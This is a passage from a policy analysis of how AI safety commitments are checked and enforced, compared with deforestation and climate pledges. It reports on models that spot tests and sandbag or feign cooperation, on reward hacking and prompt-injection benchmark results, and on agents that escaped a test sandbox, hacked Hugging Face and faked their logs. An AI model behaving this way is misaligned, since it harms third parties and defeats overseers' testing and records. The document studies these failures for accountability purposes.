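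Their results also show that a score can mean less than it seems to. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, the highest score for any commitment. But eight of them made no models that produce sound or images, so they earned the points without doing anything. The other eight averaged 83.9%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Other companies may have shared information privately without earning the point.

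The 17% average for protecting model weights comes from the paper's abstract, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because 11 companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators. Together the companies could have earned at most 10 of 48 possible points, or 20.8%.

The most recent index of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company on each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according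 to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than disclosure because it includes test results, but disclosure still counts for a lot. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the three leading companies earned their best grades in that area (Future of Life Institute). The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or is the average of a B and a D.

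A company can score high on openness and low on safety policy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities rate how much companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new criteria may explain part of the fall. IBM had the highest score, 95, but is one of the Seoul signatories without a framework for severe risks.

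| Scorecard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | Average 53%, from 13.3% to 83.3% |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Policies of 16 signatories, and any evidence of practice | Most missed part of the promise |
| METR's list | Frameworks from 20 signatories | 12 published |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of 12 frameworks | Median 18%, from 8% to 34% |
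| Future of Life Institute | Documents, benchmarks and a survey, for nine companies | C+ to F |

A low score may mean only that a company has said little. Wang and colleagues note that the companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments, so they could keep the others without reporting on them. A high score can also come from a well-written policy that staff ignore. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results.

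Earning a point for a safety practice can be strong evidence that a company follows it, even when scoring zero is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose 60 of 100 companies protect their model weights, and a company earns a point by describing how it does so. If half of the 60 describe their protections and two of the other 40 falsely claim to have them, 32 companies earn the point, and 30 of them, or 94%, deserve it. But 30 of the 68 companies that score zero also protect their weights.

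Now suppose that bad publicity pushes 12 of the careless companies to make the false claim. Then only 71% of the 42 companies with the point are careful, compared with 52% of the 58 without it. The point has become very weak evidence of whether a company is careful, because the ranking has given companies a reason to write better documents. Without some way to catch false claims, scorecards can become less informative as people use them.

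### Testing a released model

Tests of a model are harder for its developer to satisfy with promises alone. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Another measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

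These results have an advantage over every scorecard because the developer doesn't supply the evidence. They also show why one test isn't enough to judge a company's safety practice. Google makes both the model that did best on prompt injection and one of the models that did worst on reward hacking.

A good test result holds only for the amount of effort the testers put in. If every attack on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks would mean that each attack had about a 0.16% chance. Someone who tried 1,000 times would then have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks aren't independent, and attackers may never find some weaknesses, however often they try. Still, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

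Outsiders can prove that a safeguard fails much more easily than they can prove that it works. If testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%, or 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, 100,000 real attempts could still produce up to 1,000 successes. Satellite monitoring has a similar limit, since an image can prove that someone cleared a forest but not that the trees hidden by clouds are still standing.

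A developer can change a model or its filters after release, so an outsider's test result applies only to one version on one date. Outsiders usually test the model together with its filters, so they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself. That matters if someone steals the weights and runs them without the filters.

### What satellites show of AI

Analysts can find the largest AI sites in satellite images. The sharpest commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, which is fine enough to make out the halls that hold the chips, the cooling units around them, and the substations or gas turbines that supply the power. A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate roughly how much power it can use. Analysts compare images over time to see when a new hall comes into use, and check their estimates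 against building permits and power company records.

From the power, they can estimate how much computing a site could do. Suppose the cooling at a site could support 140 megawatts. A chip like Nvidia's H100, together with its share of the servers, network and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site could run around 100,000 of them. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 35% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

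100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the site could support a training run that large. The estimate is rough, since newer chips do several times more work for the same power, but outsiders could use it to find a developer that nobody had thought to ask about.

An image can identify a data center, but it can't show what the chips inside are doing. They might be training a new model or answering millions of customers. The image often can't show which developer is using the chips either, because many developers rent computing from cloud companies. One site may serve dozens of customers, and one developer may spread its work over several sites. Only the cloud company's records would connect the work to a developer.

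Safety tests and internal use of a model make no visible difference to a site. Theft of the model's weights doesn't either, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox.

Satellites would help much more in checking a promise to limit computing, as some proposed agreements between states would require. The Seoul text sets no such limit, so an image of a data centre can't show that a signatory broke any of its eight paragraphs.

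### No agreed measure of AI risk

If a developer opened all its files, including every test result and the minutes of every meeting, outsiders could check most of its process commitments, such as whether staff had tested a model before release. To check paragraph IV, they would also need to judge whether the model's risk had exceeded the threshold, and experts reading the same files could disagree about that.

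Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and other weapons was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon "and deploy" it. OpenAI's was a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. On a literal reading, a model that helped a biology student make a dangerous agent, but not spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", and Microsoft wrote that it preferred qualitative thresholds for their flexibility.

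The thresholds also depend on a baseline. Uplift is how much more someone can achieve with a model than without it, and companies define "without it" differently. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 25% with a rival's model already on sale, and 30% with the new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points against the first baseline and five against the second. If each company compares its new model with the most recent release, small increases that nobody counts as severe can add up to a large one.

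Forest pledges have similar trouble with baselines, but a forest baseline stays fixed once agreed. INPE, for example, still uses its old threshold of 6.25 hectares. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Some revision is sensible in a young field, and the Seoul text allows it. But anyone judging a decision must find the version that applied on the day, and a company about to cross a threshold can rewrite it first.

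xAI's framework shows how slippery this can be. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI broke no promise by this, since the thresholds were only a draft. METR, for its part, counts xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks do have capability thresholds, so two careful readers of one public document reached different conclusions about whether the threshold exists.

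Wang and colleagues' two scorers had the same difficulty with much simpler questions about the White House commitments. They agreed on 75.6% of their yes-or-no decisions before discussion, compared with the 50% expected if each had awarded half of the points at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording.

Wording is the easier part to improve. A company could replace "meaningful assistance" with a score on a named test, such as 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and anyone with access could then check the result. But the score depends on how hard the testers try. A model might solve 20% of the tasks when asked plainly, 45% with better tools and 60% after some extra training. Only the extra training takes it past the threshold, and a company that wants to release the model has little reason to do that training. Only seven of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison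 include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes models that can tell evaluations from real use and sometimes respond by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or appearing more cooperative than they are. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already affected the results of tests of how well models follow their developers' intentions. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for recognising tests.

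Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 60% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will record misbehaviour in 4% of tests. If the company's limit is 5%, the model passes, although it exceeds the limit in use. The testers could correct the figure by dividing it by 0.4, the share of tests the model fails to recognise, but only if they knew that share and the unrecognised tests resembled real tasks.

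Errors in forest maps are easier to estimate because someone can visit a sample of places and see whether the trees are there. There are no past cases to compare with forecasts of the severe harms that safety frameworks address, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Suppose one expert thinks that each new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Ten releases without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so they would give little evidence for either estimate over the other, even though one is ten times as high.

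Hectares and tonnes are conventions too, and governments choose definitions and baselines that suit them. But once people settle on a definition, they can measure separately and expect similar answers, because a hectare is the same size for everyone and a tonne of hard coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. AI companies have no common unit that a critic could use to redo their calculations. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, and that none published estimates of the probability and severity of the harms it had identified.

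Regulators have begun to ask for safety commitments that are easier to measure. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define "measurable" risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies still set their own risk levels under the European code, so two firms could measure carefully and still have no way to compare their results.

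Measurable thresholds can also miss the danger they are meant to limit. A rule such as "The model must not help a novice make a weapon" describes the actual danger, but people will argue over whether a model meets it. It is easier to check whether a model scores below 50% on a test, but a dangerous model could still pass, and a developer that knows the number can aim just under it. Smaller forest clearings spread after 2008, possibly because ranchers were deliberately staying under INPE's threshold of 6.25 hectares. Researchers could see those clearings in other satellite data, but outsiders may have no second record for an AI model that has passed the one agreed test.

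## What followed when broken forest and climate promises were visible

Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, according to Gabriel (2025), in *Amazônia registra 3º menor desmatamento da história*. In 2004 the government also began using DETER, INPE's satellite alerts, to send officers to new clearings. The fall fits the idea that people stop breaking a rule once others can see them do it. But in the same years the government created protected areas and restricted credit, and the prices of soy and beef changed, so we can't tell from the timing alone what caused the fall.

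### What cloud cover reveals about enforcement

Comparing places with more and less enforcement doesn't settle the question either. Officers go where clearing is worst, so municipalities with many fines also tend to have heavy clearing, and enforcement can look useless even if it works. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, got round this problem by using cloud cover. Clouds hid the ground in the images DETER relied on at the time, so INPE issued no alerts for cloudy areas and officers were less likely to go there. Enforcement therefore varied for a reason that had little to do with how much forest people wanted to clear.

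Assunção and colleagues studied 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. There is no record of where officers went, so they counted the deforestation fines issued by Ibama, the federal environmental agency. They estimated that ten more percentage points of cloud cover in a year meant 5.6% fewer fines. Then they took only the differences in fines that clouds could explain and compared them with the clearing that PRODES, INPE's annual survey, recorded a year later.

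Each extra fine was associated with about 5% less clearing. The average municipality had 10.5 fines and lost 13.3 square kilometres of forest a year. Increasing fines by half, or about five per municipality, would therefore cut clearing by about 25%, or just over three square kilometres a year. A direct comparison of fines and clearing that did not use cloud cover showed almost no effect.

Clouds also bring rain, which affects farming and makes it harder to burn felled trees. Assunção and colleagues therefore adjusted for rainfall, temperature, farm prices and any areas also hidden in the PRODES images. They also found that next year's clouds did not predict this year's fines. If they had, it would have suggested that something else linked clouds and fines.

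The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Within the margin of error, increasing enforcement by half might cut clearing by anywhere from 2% to 50%. The link between clouds and fines barely passes the usual test of strength for this method. PRODES doesn't count small plots or regrown forest, so part of the measured reduction may be clearing that ranchers moved to places where the survey would miss it.

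Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used the same cloud method and found that enforcement guided by DETER significantly reduced homicides in the region. Gaps in PRODES can't explain that result, though any flaw in the cloud method would affect both studies.

Assunção and colleagues also simulated the Amazon with less enforcement. The actual loss from 2007 to 2016 was 69,500 square kilometres. The model estimates a loss of 279,000 with fines at their 2002–2004 level, before DETER, and 338,000 with no fines. The first estimate is plausible because it averages about 27,900 square kilometres a year, almost exactly the 2004 figure. The second requires more extrapolation because it implies a higher yearly loss than INPE has ever recorded. Neither simulation can separate the effect of the satellites from that of extra officers, because only the number of fines changes in the model.

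Ibama collects few of the fines it issues, so fines may not have been what deterred people. Officers can also seize or destroy tractors and other equipment, but they have to arrive while the clearing is still under way, because owners don't leave expensive machines behind. An early alert therefore raises the penalty as well as the chance of getting caught. It is unclear from the study whether people cleared less because they feared punishment or because they had lost their equipment.

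### The same satellites under different governments

INPE has published its annual survey throughout the past two decades, while federal policy has changed several times.

| Year to July | Area cleared (sq km) | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 | Government launches its action plan against deforestation |
| 2012 | 4,571 | Plan in force |
| 2018 | about 7,500 | Plan in force |
| 2021 | about 13,000 | Plan ended in 2020 |
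| 2022 | about 11,600 | No plan |
| 2025 | 5,796 | Plan restored in 2023 |
| 2026 | 3,335 (estimate) | Plan in force |

Clearing rose by about 65% between 2012 and 2018, although the satellites and the plan were in place. A new Forest Code in 2012 forgave many illegal clearings from before July 2008, which may have led people to expect another pardon.

Forest clearing in Brazil rose faster under Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, whose government relaxed inspections and penalties and ended the action plan. Average annual clearing in his four years was 60% higher than in the previous four, according to Superinteressante. The breach was plainly visible, and in August 2019 the government dismissed INPE's director after Bolsonaro had disputed the agency's figures. Germany and Norway suspended payments for forest protection that month, but clearing rose for two more years.

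The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group where Assunção and Gandour worked, had warned of this. In November 2019 its report *Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* estimated that a proposed 50% cut in the budget for monitoring and enforcement could raise clearing by 45%. The later rise can't confirm that forecast on its own, because the government also weakened enforcement in other ways, and the pandemic and high commodity prices came soon after.

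President Lula restored the plan when he returned to office in 2023. In the year to July 2026, clearing was 71% below its 2022 level and 27% below the previous record low, set in 2012. Better images can't explain the fall, because they should have helped INPE find more clearing.

Other causes probably contributed. Clearing had already begun to fall in the year to July 2022, before the change of government. Veja points out that no single measure explains the decline, which also depends on states, municipalities and the economic conditions that make new land worth clearing. In the Cerrado savanna, clearing fell 48% over the same four years, although landowners there can legally clear most of their land and so have less to fear from fines. The federal government also launched a control plan for the Cerrado, so the comparison doesn't isolate economic causes.

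Still, clearing fell after the government strengthened enforcement in 2004, rose after it weakened enforcement from 2019, and fell again after 2023. Together with the cloud study, this pattern makes it likely that enforcement accounts for a good part of the changes. Monitoring was at least as good in the years when clearing rose as in the years when it fell.

### Fines, embargoes and credit

The Environment Ministry's figures for the four years to 2026 give an idea of how much enforcement the fall required. Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026) lists 76,000 inspection actions, more than 15,000 violation notices and R$11.8 billion in fines for damage to vegetation. Ibama also embargoed more than 18,000 square kilometres. An embargo bars the owner from using the land until the case is resolved and can cut off access to farm loans, so it may cost the owner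 much more than an unpaid fine.

Ibama can now impose an embargo without visiting the farm. Its staff compare satellite images of a clearing with issued permits, and if they find no permit for it, they impose the embargo and open a case. The owner can get the embargo lifted by proving that he had permission. *Câmara aprova urgência de projeto para barrar operações do Ibama* (2026) reports that Ibama used this method on 5,000 farms and 70,000 hectares in five states in 2025, about six months before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate conference.

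That averages 14 hectares a farm, which would rarely justify an expedition. If a team could inspect five farms a week, 20 teams would need about a year to visit them all. By acting directly on the images, Ibama could penalise clearings that it could previously see but lacked the resources to pursue.

The government has had less success in tightening farm credit. A rule from the National Monetary Council, which regulates Brazilian banking, requires banks to check PRODES before granting subsidised loans and to refuse them for properties with illegal clearing dated after 31 July 2019. Brasil 247's *CMN aprova ajustes em normas para concessão de crédito rural* reports that in December 2025 the council delayed the rule for larger farms until April 2026. It took effect on 1 April, but on 12 May the council postponed it again after pressure from farm groups, according to Agência Brasil's *CMN adia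 bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026). The largest properties now have until January 2027 and the smallest until January 2028. Producers whom banks had turned down in the meantime could apply again.

The rule applied for only six weeks, so it can't explain much of the fall to July 2026. Restrictions on credit for land under embargo are older and may have mattered more. Wisentainer (2026), in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, found that the delay benefited farms with deforestation in Mato Grosso, which had received subsidised loans that banks could have refused under the new rule.

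### The campaign against remote embargoes

Members of Congress who represent farming interests have responded by trying to limit how Ibama uses the images. On 20 May 2026 the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill that would forbid embargoes based only on remote detection. Ibama would also have to notify owners and give them reasonable time to reply before imposing an embargo. The bill went to the Senate, and the president can sign or veto it if senators approve it, according to Exame's *Câmara aprova projeto que limita fiscalização do Ibama contra desmatamento ilegal* (2026).

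Marussa Boldrin, who steered the bill through the Chamber, argued that producers find their property embargoed without an inspection or a chance to defend themselves. She also complained in O Liberal's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental* that some had lost access to farm credit because of satellite images. The Environment Ministry and environmental groups replied that the bill would weaken enforcement.

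The farmers have a point about evidence, since the property registry contains errors and a permit may exist but be missing from the records. But under the present system, an owner with a permit can prove it and get the embargo lifted. The bill would often force Ibama to go back to visiting farms one by one, so it would detect just as many clearings but could punish far fewer.

Two other bills touch on the same powers. On 2 September the Senate approved a bill that would make it easier to lift embargoes on land with environmental violations and sent it to the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026). In November a Senate committee backed a bill on environmental monitoring with drones and AI. According to Folha Popular's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental*, it would bar penalties,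 embargoes and credit restrictions based only on automated systems, and would require a person to confirm the finding first. This bill seems milder than the Chamber's, since an official could presumably confirm a clearing without leaving the office.

Success against deforestation may have made these bills easier to pass. The Institute for Democracy and Sustainability, a Brazilian research group, examined 66 recorded votes in Congress between 2023 and July 2026 and found that the environmental side lost 46 of them. In Sampi's *Em 4 anos, Congresso aprova retrocessos ambientais, diz relatório* (2026), experts suggest that the drop in clearing reduced international pressure on Brazilian companies, and that those companies then put less pressure on Congress. They also blame the government's lack of a majority, so the drop is at most part of the explanation.

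### A global pledge without penalties

The Glasgow forest declaration gives nobody the power that Ibama has in Brazil. The *Forest Declaration Assessment*, a yearly report by research and campaign groups, compares the world's progress with a straight path from the 2018–2020 average loss of 8.3 million hectares a year to zero in 2030. On that path, the 2025 loss would have been about 4.2 million hectares, but it was seven million, according to Correio do Estado's *Desmatamento global diminui, mas continua elevado*. That was still the lowest yearly loss since the pledge. If the loss kept falling by about 1.2 million hectares a year, the world would still lose about one million hectares in 2030.

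Most of the improvement came from tropical Latin America, where losses were a third below the baseline. The assessment attributes much of this to Brazil's action plan and stronger enforcement. The Congo Basin lost 2.4 million hectares in 2025, nearly as much as the 2.5 million lost in Latin America. The assessment found no comparable effort to stop clearing there.

Global maps and alerts cover both Brazil and the Congo Basin, so a difference in observation is unlikely to explain why only Brazil improved. Farming, logging and mining drive the clearing in the Congo Basin, and its governments have less money and fewer officers than Brazil's. Some of them may lack the capacity rather than the will to keep the promise, and fining a poor government would do little to help.

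Even the gains in Latin America could be short-lived. They depend on the choices of a few governments, according to the assessment reported in The Straits Times' *Global deforestation slowed in 2025 but surged in Congo basin*, and recent elections in Colombia and Peru brought in presidents who favour more mining. A government can abandon a forest policy after an election without breaking any rule that another country could enforce.

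Down To Earth's *Global forest health in crisis, deforestation off charts by 63%*, on the 2025 edition of the assessment, cites estimates that between 61% and 94% of tropical deforestation for agriculture is illegal. Many countries therefore already have national laws and penalties against this clearing but lack enforcement.

Companies face even less pressure to keep their pledges. Only 3% of companies in the 2025 assessment were implementing strong deforestation commitments as expected, and 14 major companies publicly weakened or withdrew a commitment during 2025. Campaigners counted them, but no regulator could fine them for it. The EU's deforestation law would change that for goods sold in Europe, if it takes effect on schedule.

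According to *Küresel orman kaybı 2025'te 7 milyon hektara ulaştı, 2030 hedefi geride kaldı*, the 2026 assessment concludes that voluntary promises won't be enough and calls for binding rules and effective enforcement. It also mentions the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a fund launched at COP30 that is meant to pay countries for keeping their forests. These payments still depend on satellite evidence, but a government that clears forest loses income, so no other state has to punish it. The fund needs large contributions to work, and shortly before COP30 only Brazil had promised money, $1 billion.

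### Climate promises with and without a fine

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, set binding emissions targets for developed countries for 2008–2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. If it was allowed 500 million tonnes and emitted 600 million, its next limit would fall by 130 million. It would also lose the right to sell emissions credits and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

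Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its own inventory put them about 17% above that level in 2009, so the breach was already public. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the treaty, and its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would have cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Canada never faced the penalty, which would mainly have been a tougher limit in a second period that it did not intend to join.

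Kyoto's penalties worked better against smaller failures. In April 2008 the treaty's compliance committee suspended Greece from emissions trading because its system for compiling its emissions inventory was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights that November. It wanted to stay in the market, and fixing its statistics cost much less than Canada would have paid to cut its emissions by a fifth.

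All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, nine of them by buying credits. But the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada left. Emissions in eastern Europe had collapsed with heavy industry after 1990, well before the targets took effect. Downs and colleagues' objection to good compliance records applies here, because many of the countries that complied had promised little more than they would have done anyway.

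Dropping Kyoto's penalties attracted nearly every country to the Paris Agreement, including large emitters that had avoided binding limits under Kyoto. But it also means that when a country misses its target, other governments can do little except criticise it in public. The United States left anyway, so removing the penalties didn't prevent withdrawals either.

Domestic courts have sometimes imposed consequences that the treaties lack. In a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, a campaign group, the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law, and official emissions figures showed how much further emissions had to fall. The government closed a coal plant early and limited production at others, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below 1990 levels, partly because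 of a mild winter and the pandemic. Courts can enforce promises this way only where judges are independent and governments obey them.

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, imposes a price and a penalty on individual companies. It covers power stations, factories, airlines and, since 2024, shipping. The EU sets a limit on total emissions and issues allowances up to that limit, some free and the rest by auction. Operators report their emissions each year under a monitoring plan that regulators have approved, and an accredited outside verifier checks the report. Most operators calculate their emissions from fuel use, though some measure the gas in the chimney. Operators must then hand in one allowance for each tonne they emitted.

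An operator that hands in too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, a rate that has risen with inflation since 2013. It must also hand in the missing allowances the next year, and its government publishes its name. A plant that is 10,000 tonnes short when allowances cost €70 saves €700,000 at first, but then owes a €1 million fine and still has to buy the allowances. Because the fine comes on top of the missing allowances, an open breach loses money at any allowance price.

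The plant could instead hide the 10,000 tonnes in a false report. It would keep the €700,000 if nobody noticed and pay €1.7 million if somebody did. Under Becker's model, the threat deters this only if the chance of detection exceeds 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. So the scheme still depends on good checks, and the operator pays its own verifier. But fuel purchases leave records outside the plant, and regulators can substitute their own estimate if a report is missing or unsatisfactory.

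Operators responsible for more than 99% of the covered emissions hand in enough allowances each year, and by 2024 emissions from power stations and factories in the system were roughly half their 2005 level. The fine accounts for only part of this drop, because renewable energy subsidies and the decline of some industries also contributed. In the first years the fine achieved very little. Nearly everyone complied, but the limit required hardly any cuts because governments had issued more allowances than companies needed. The surplus became obvious when the first verified figures came out in 2006, and by the end of 2007 an allowance cost almost nothing.

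### Seeing a breach and making it costly

| Case | What outsiders could see | Penalty for a breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2004–2012 | Annual maps and frequent alerts | Fines, embargoes, seized equipment | Clearing fell by about 83% |
| Brazil, 2019–2022 | The same, with better images | Similar in law, less often applied | Clearing averaged 60% more than in the previous four years |
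| Congo Basin, 2025 | Global maps and alerts | None under the Glasgow pledge | Loss close to Latin America's |
| Canada under Kyoto | A national inventory | A stricter limit in the next period | Canada withdrew before it applied |
| Paris targets | National reports and reviews | None under the treaty | Criticism, and sometimes a court case |
| EU emissions trading | A verified figure for each plant | €100 a tonne plus the missing allowances | Nearly full compliance |

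Observation clearly isn't enough to make governments keep their promises. Deforestation in Brazil rose while INPE was recording it, and Canada itself published the figures that showed it was missing its Kyoto target. The EU's emissions trading system differs from Kyoto mainly in who can escape the penalty. Canada could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but a German steelworks can leave the trading system only by closing or falling below the size the rules cover.

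Some enforcement is possible without observation from outside. Before DETER existed, Ibama used informants and a telephone hotline to find and fine some of the people who cleared forest. In the cloud study's simulations, fines at that earlier level prevented about 59,000 square kilometres of clearing over ten years compared with no fines. The rise in fines after DETER prevented about 210,000 more. These are rough model estimates, but they suggest that penalties can work with poor information and work much better with good information.

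Evidence can also lead to a penalty that a government would otherwise have had no reason to impose, as in the CFC-11 case, where atmospheric measurements exposed banned production in eastern China. China inspected its factories only after researchers published their findings. Its government had the power to act and came under pressure to use it. Brazil's government from 2019 to 2022 had the same evidence that its predecessors had used and also faced pressure from foreign governments, but it chose not to act.

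These cases give considerable support to the penalties-first view of AI safety promises, since publishing a breach had little effect where nobody was able and willing to penalize it. They also limit that view, because the penalties depended on detailed monitoring. The EU could not charge €100 a tonne without knowing how many tonnes each plant emits, and Ibama could not place embargoes on 5,000 farms without images of each one.

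Monitoring can also have consequences years later. The government in power from 2019 to 2022 ignored INPE's record of clearing, but the record survived, and the new credit rule reaches back to 31 July 2019. If the rule takes effect in 2027 as planned, banks will have to refuse subsidised loans to owners who cleared forest illegally when hardly anyone was enforcing the law.

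## How shortfalls at AI developers became known, and what followed

Some shortfalls at AI developers, like forest clearings on satellite images, are visible to anyone, such as when a company has published no safety framework or has rewritten a pledge. Others happen inside test environments, and the public learns of them only if a victim or the developer discloses them. California has sued over incidents of this second kind. No authority is known to have penalised a company for a missing framework or a rewritten pledge, although these come closer to breaking what the companies promised in Seoul.

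### Missed deadlines and late documents

By December 2025, six of the 20 Seoul signatories were ten months late with a safety framework. The Seoul text sets no penalty for this, and investors do not appear to have imposed one either. Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion without a framework seven months after the deadline, and Zhipu AI and Minimax, which also lacked one, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. All three might have raised more with a framework.

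Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available on 25 March 2025 but published the model card with its test results about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the first version experimental and planned to publish a card once the model was generally available. The Seoul text doesn't define a release or set a date for publishing results, so Google could deny any breach. OpenAI published no model card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

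xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4, which it released on 9 July 2025. Five days after the release, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably agreed the terms earlier, but the missing card did not hold them up. The companies paid for these lapses mainly in critical press coverage and low marks on the scorecards.

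### Pledges rewritten in public

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also adds published risk reports.

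A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead, and nobody is safer. But the same reasoning lets every company carry on. Suppose four developers have models of similar ability, and all four models cross a dangerous threshold. Since no developer has a significant lead, this rule would not make any of them pause, while a rule like Anthropic's old one would have required all four to.

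The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach as the science develops, but paragraph IV has no exception for competition. A policy of continuing development because a rival is close is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risk the company can't reduce, though nobody has the authority to rule on this. Anthropic still came first in the Future of Life Institute's index in July, which included evidence collected more than three months after the change.

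Other companies wrote exceptions into their frameworks. In February 2025 Google said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and Meta limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company with such a clause can drop a safeguard without breaching its framework, so outsiders checking for breaches may never find one.

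### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The best-known failure inside an AI developer became public because it harmed another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

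Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible and published a detailed account on 26 August.

OpenAI was fairly quick to speak once it knew, but it found out too late. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face, and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Mission Local reports that the agents first reached the internet through a software flaw between June and July. METR's independent investigation found that they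 had also faked parts of their activity logs. Those false entries in OpenAI's records could mislead an honest company as easily as an outside inspector.

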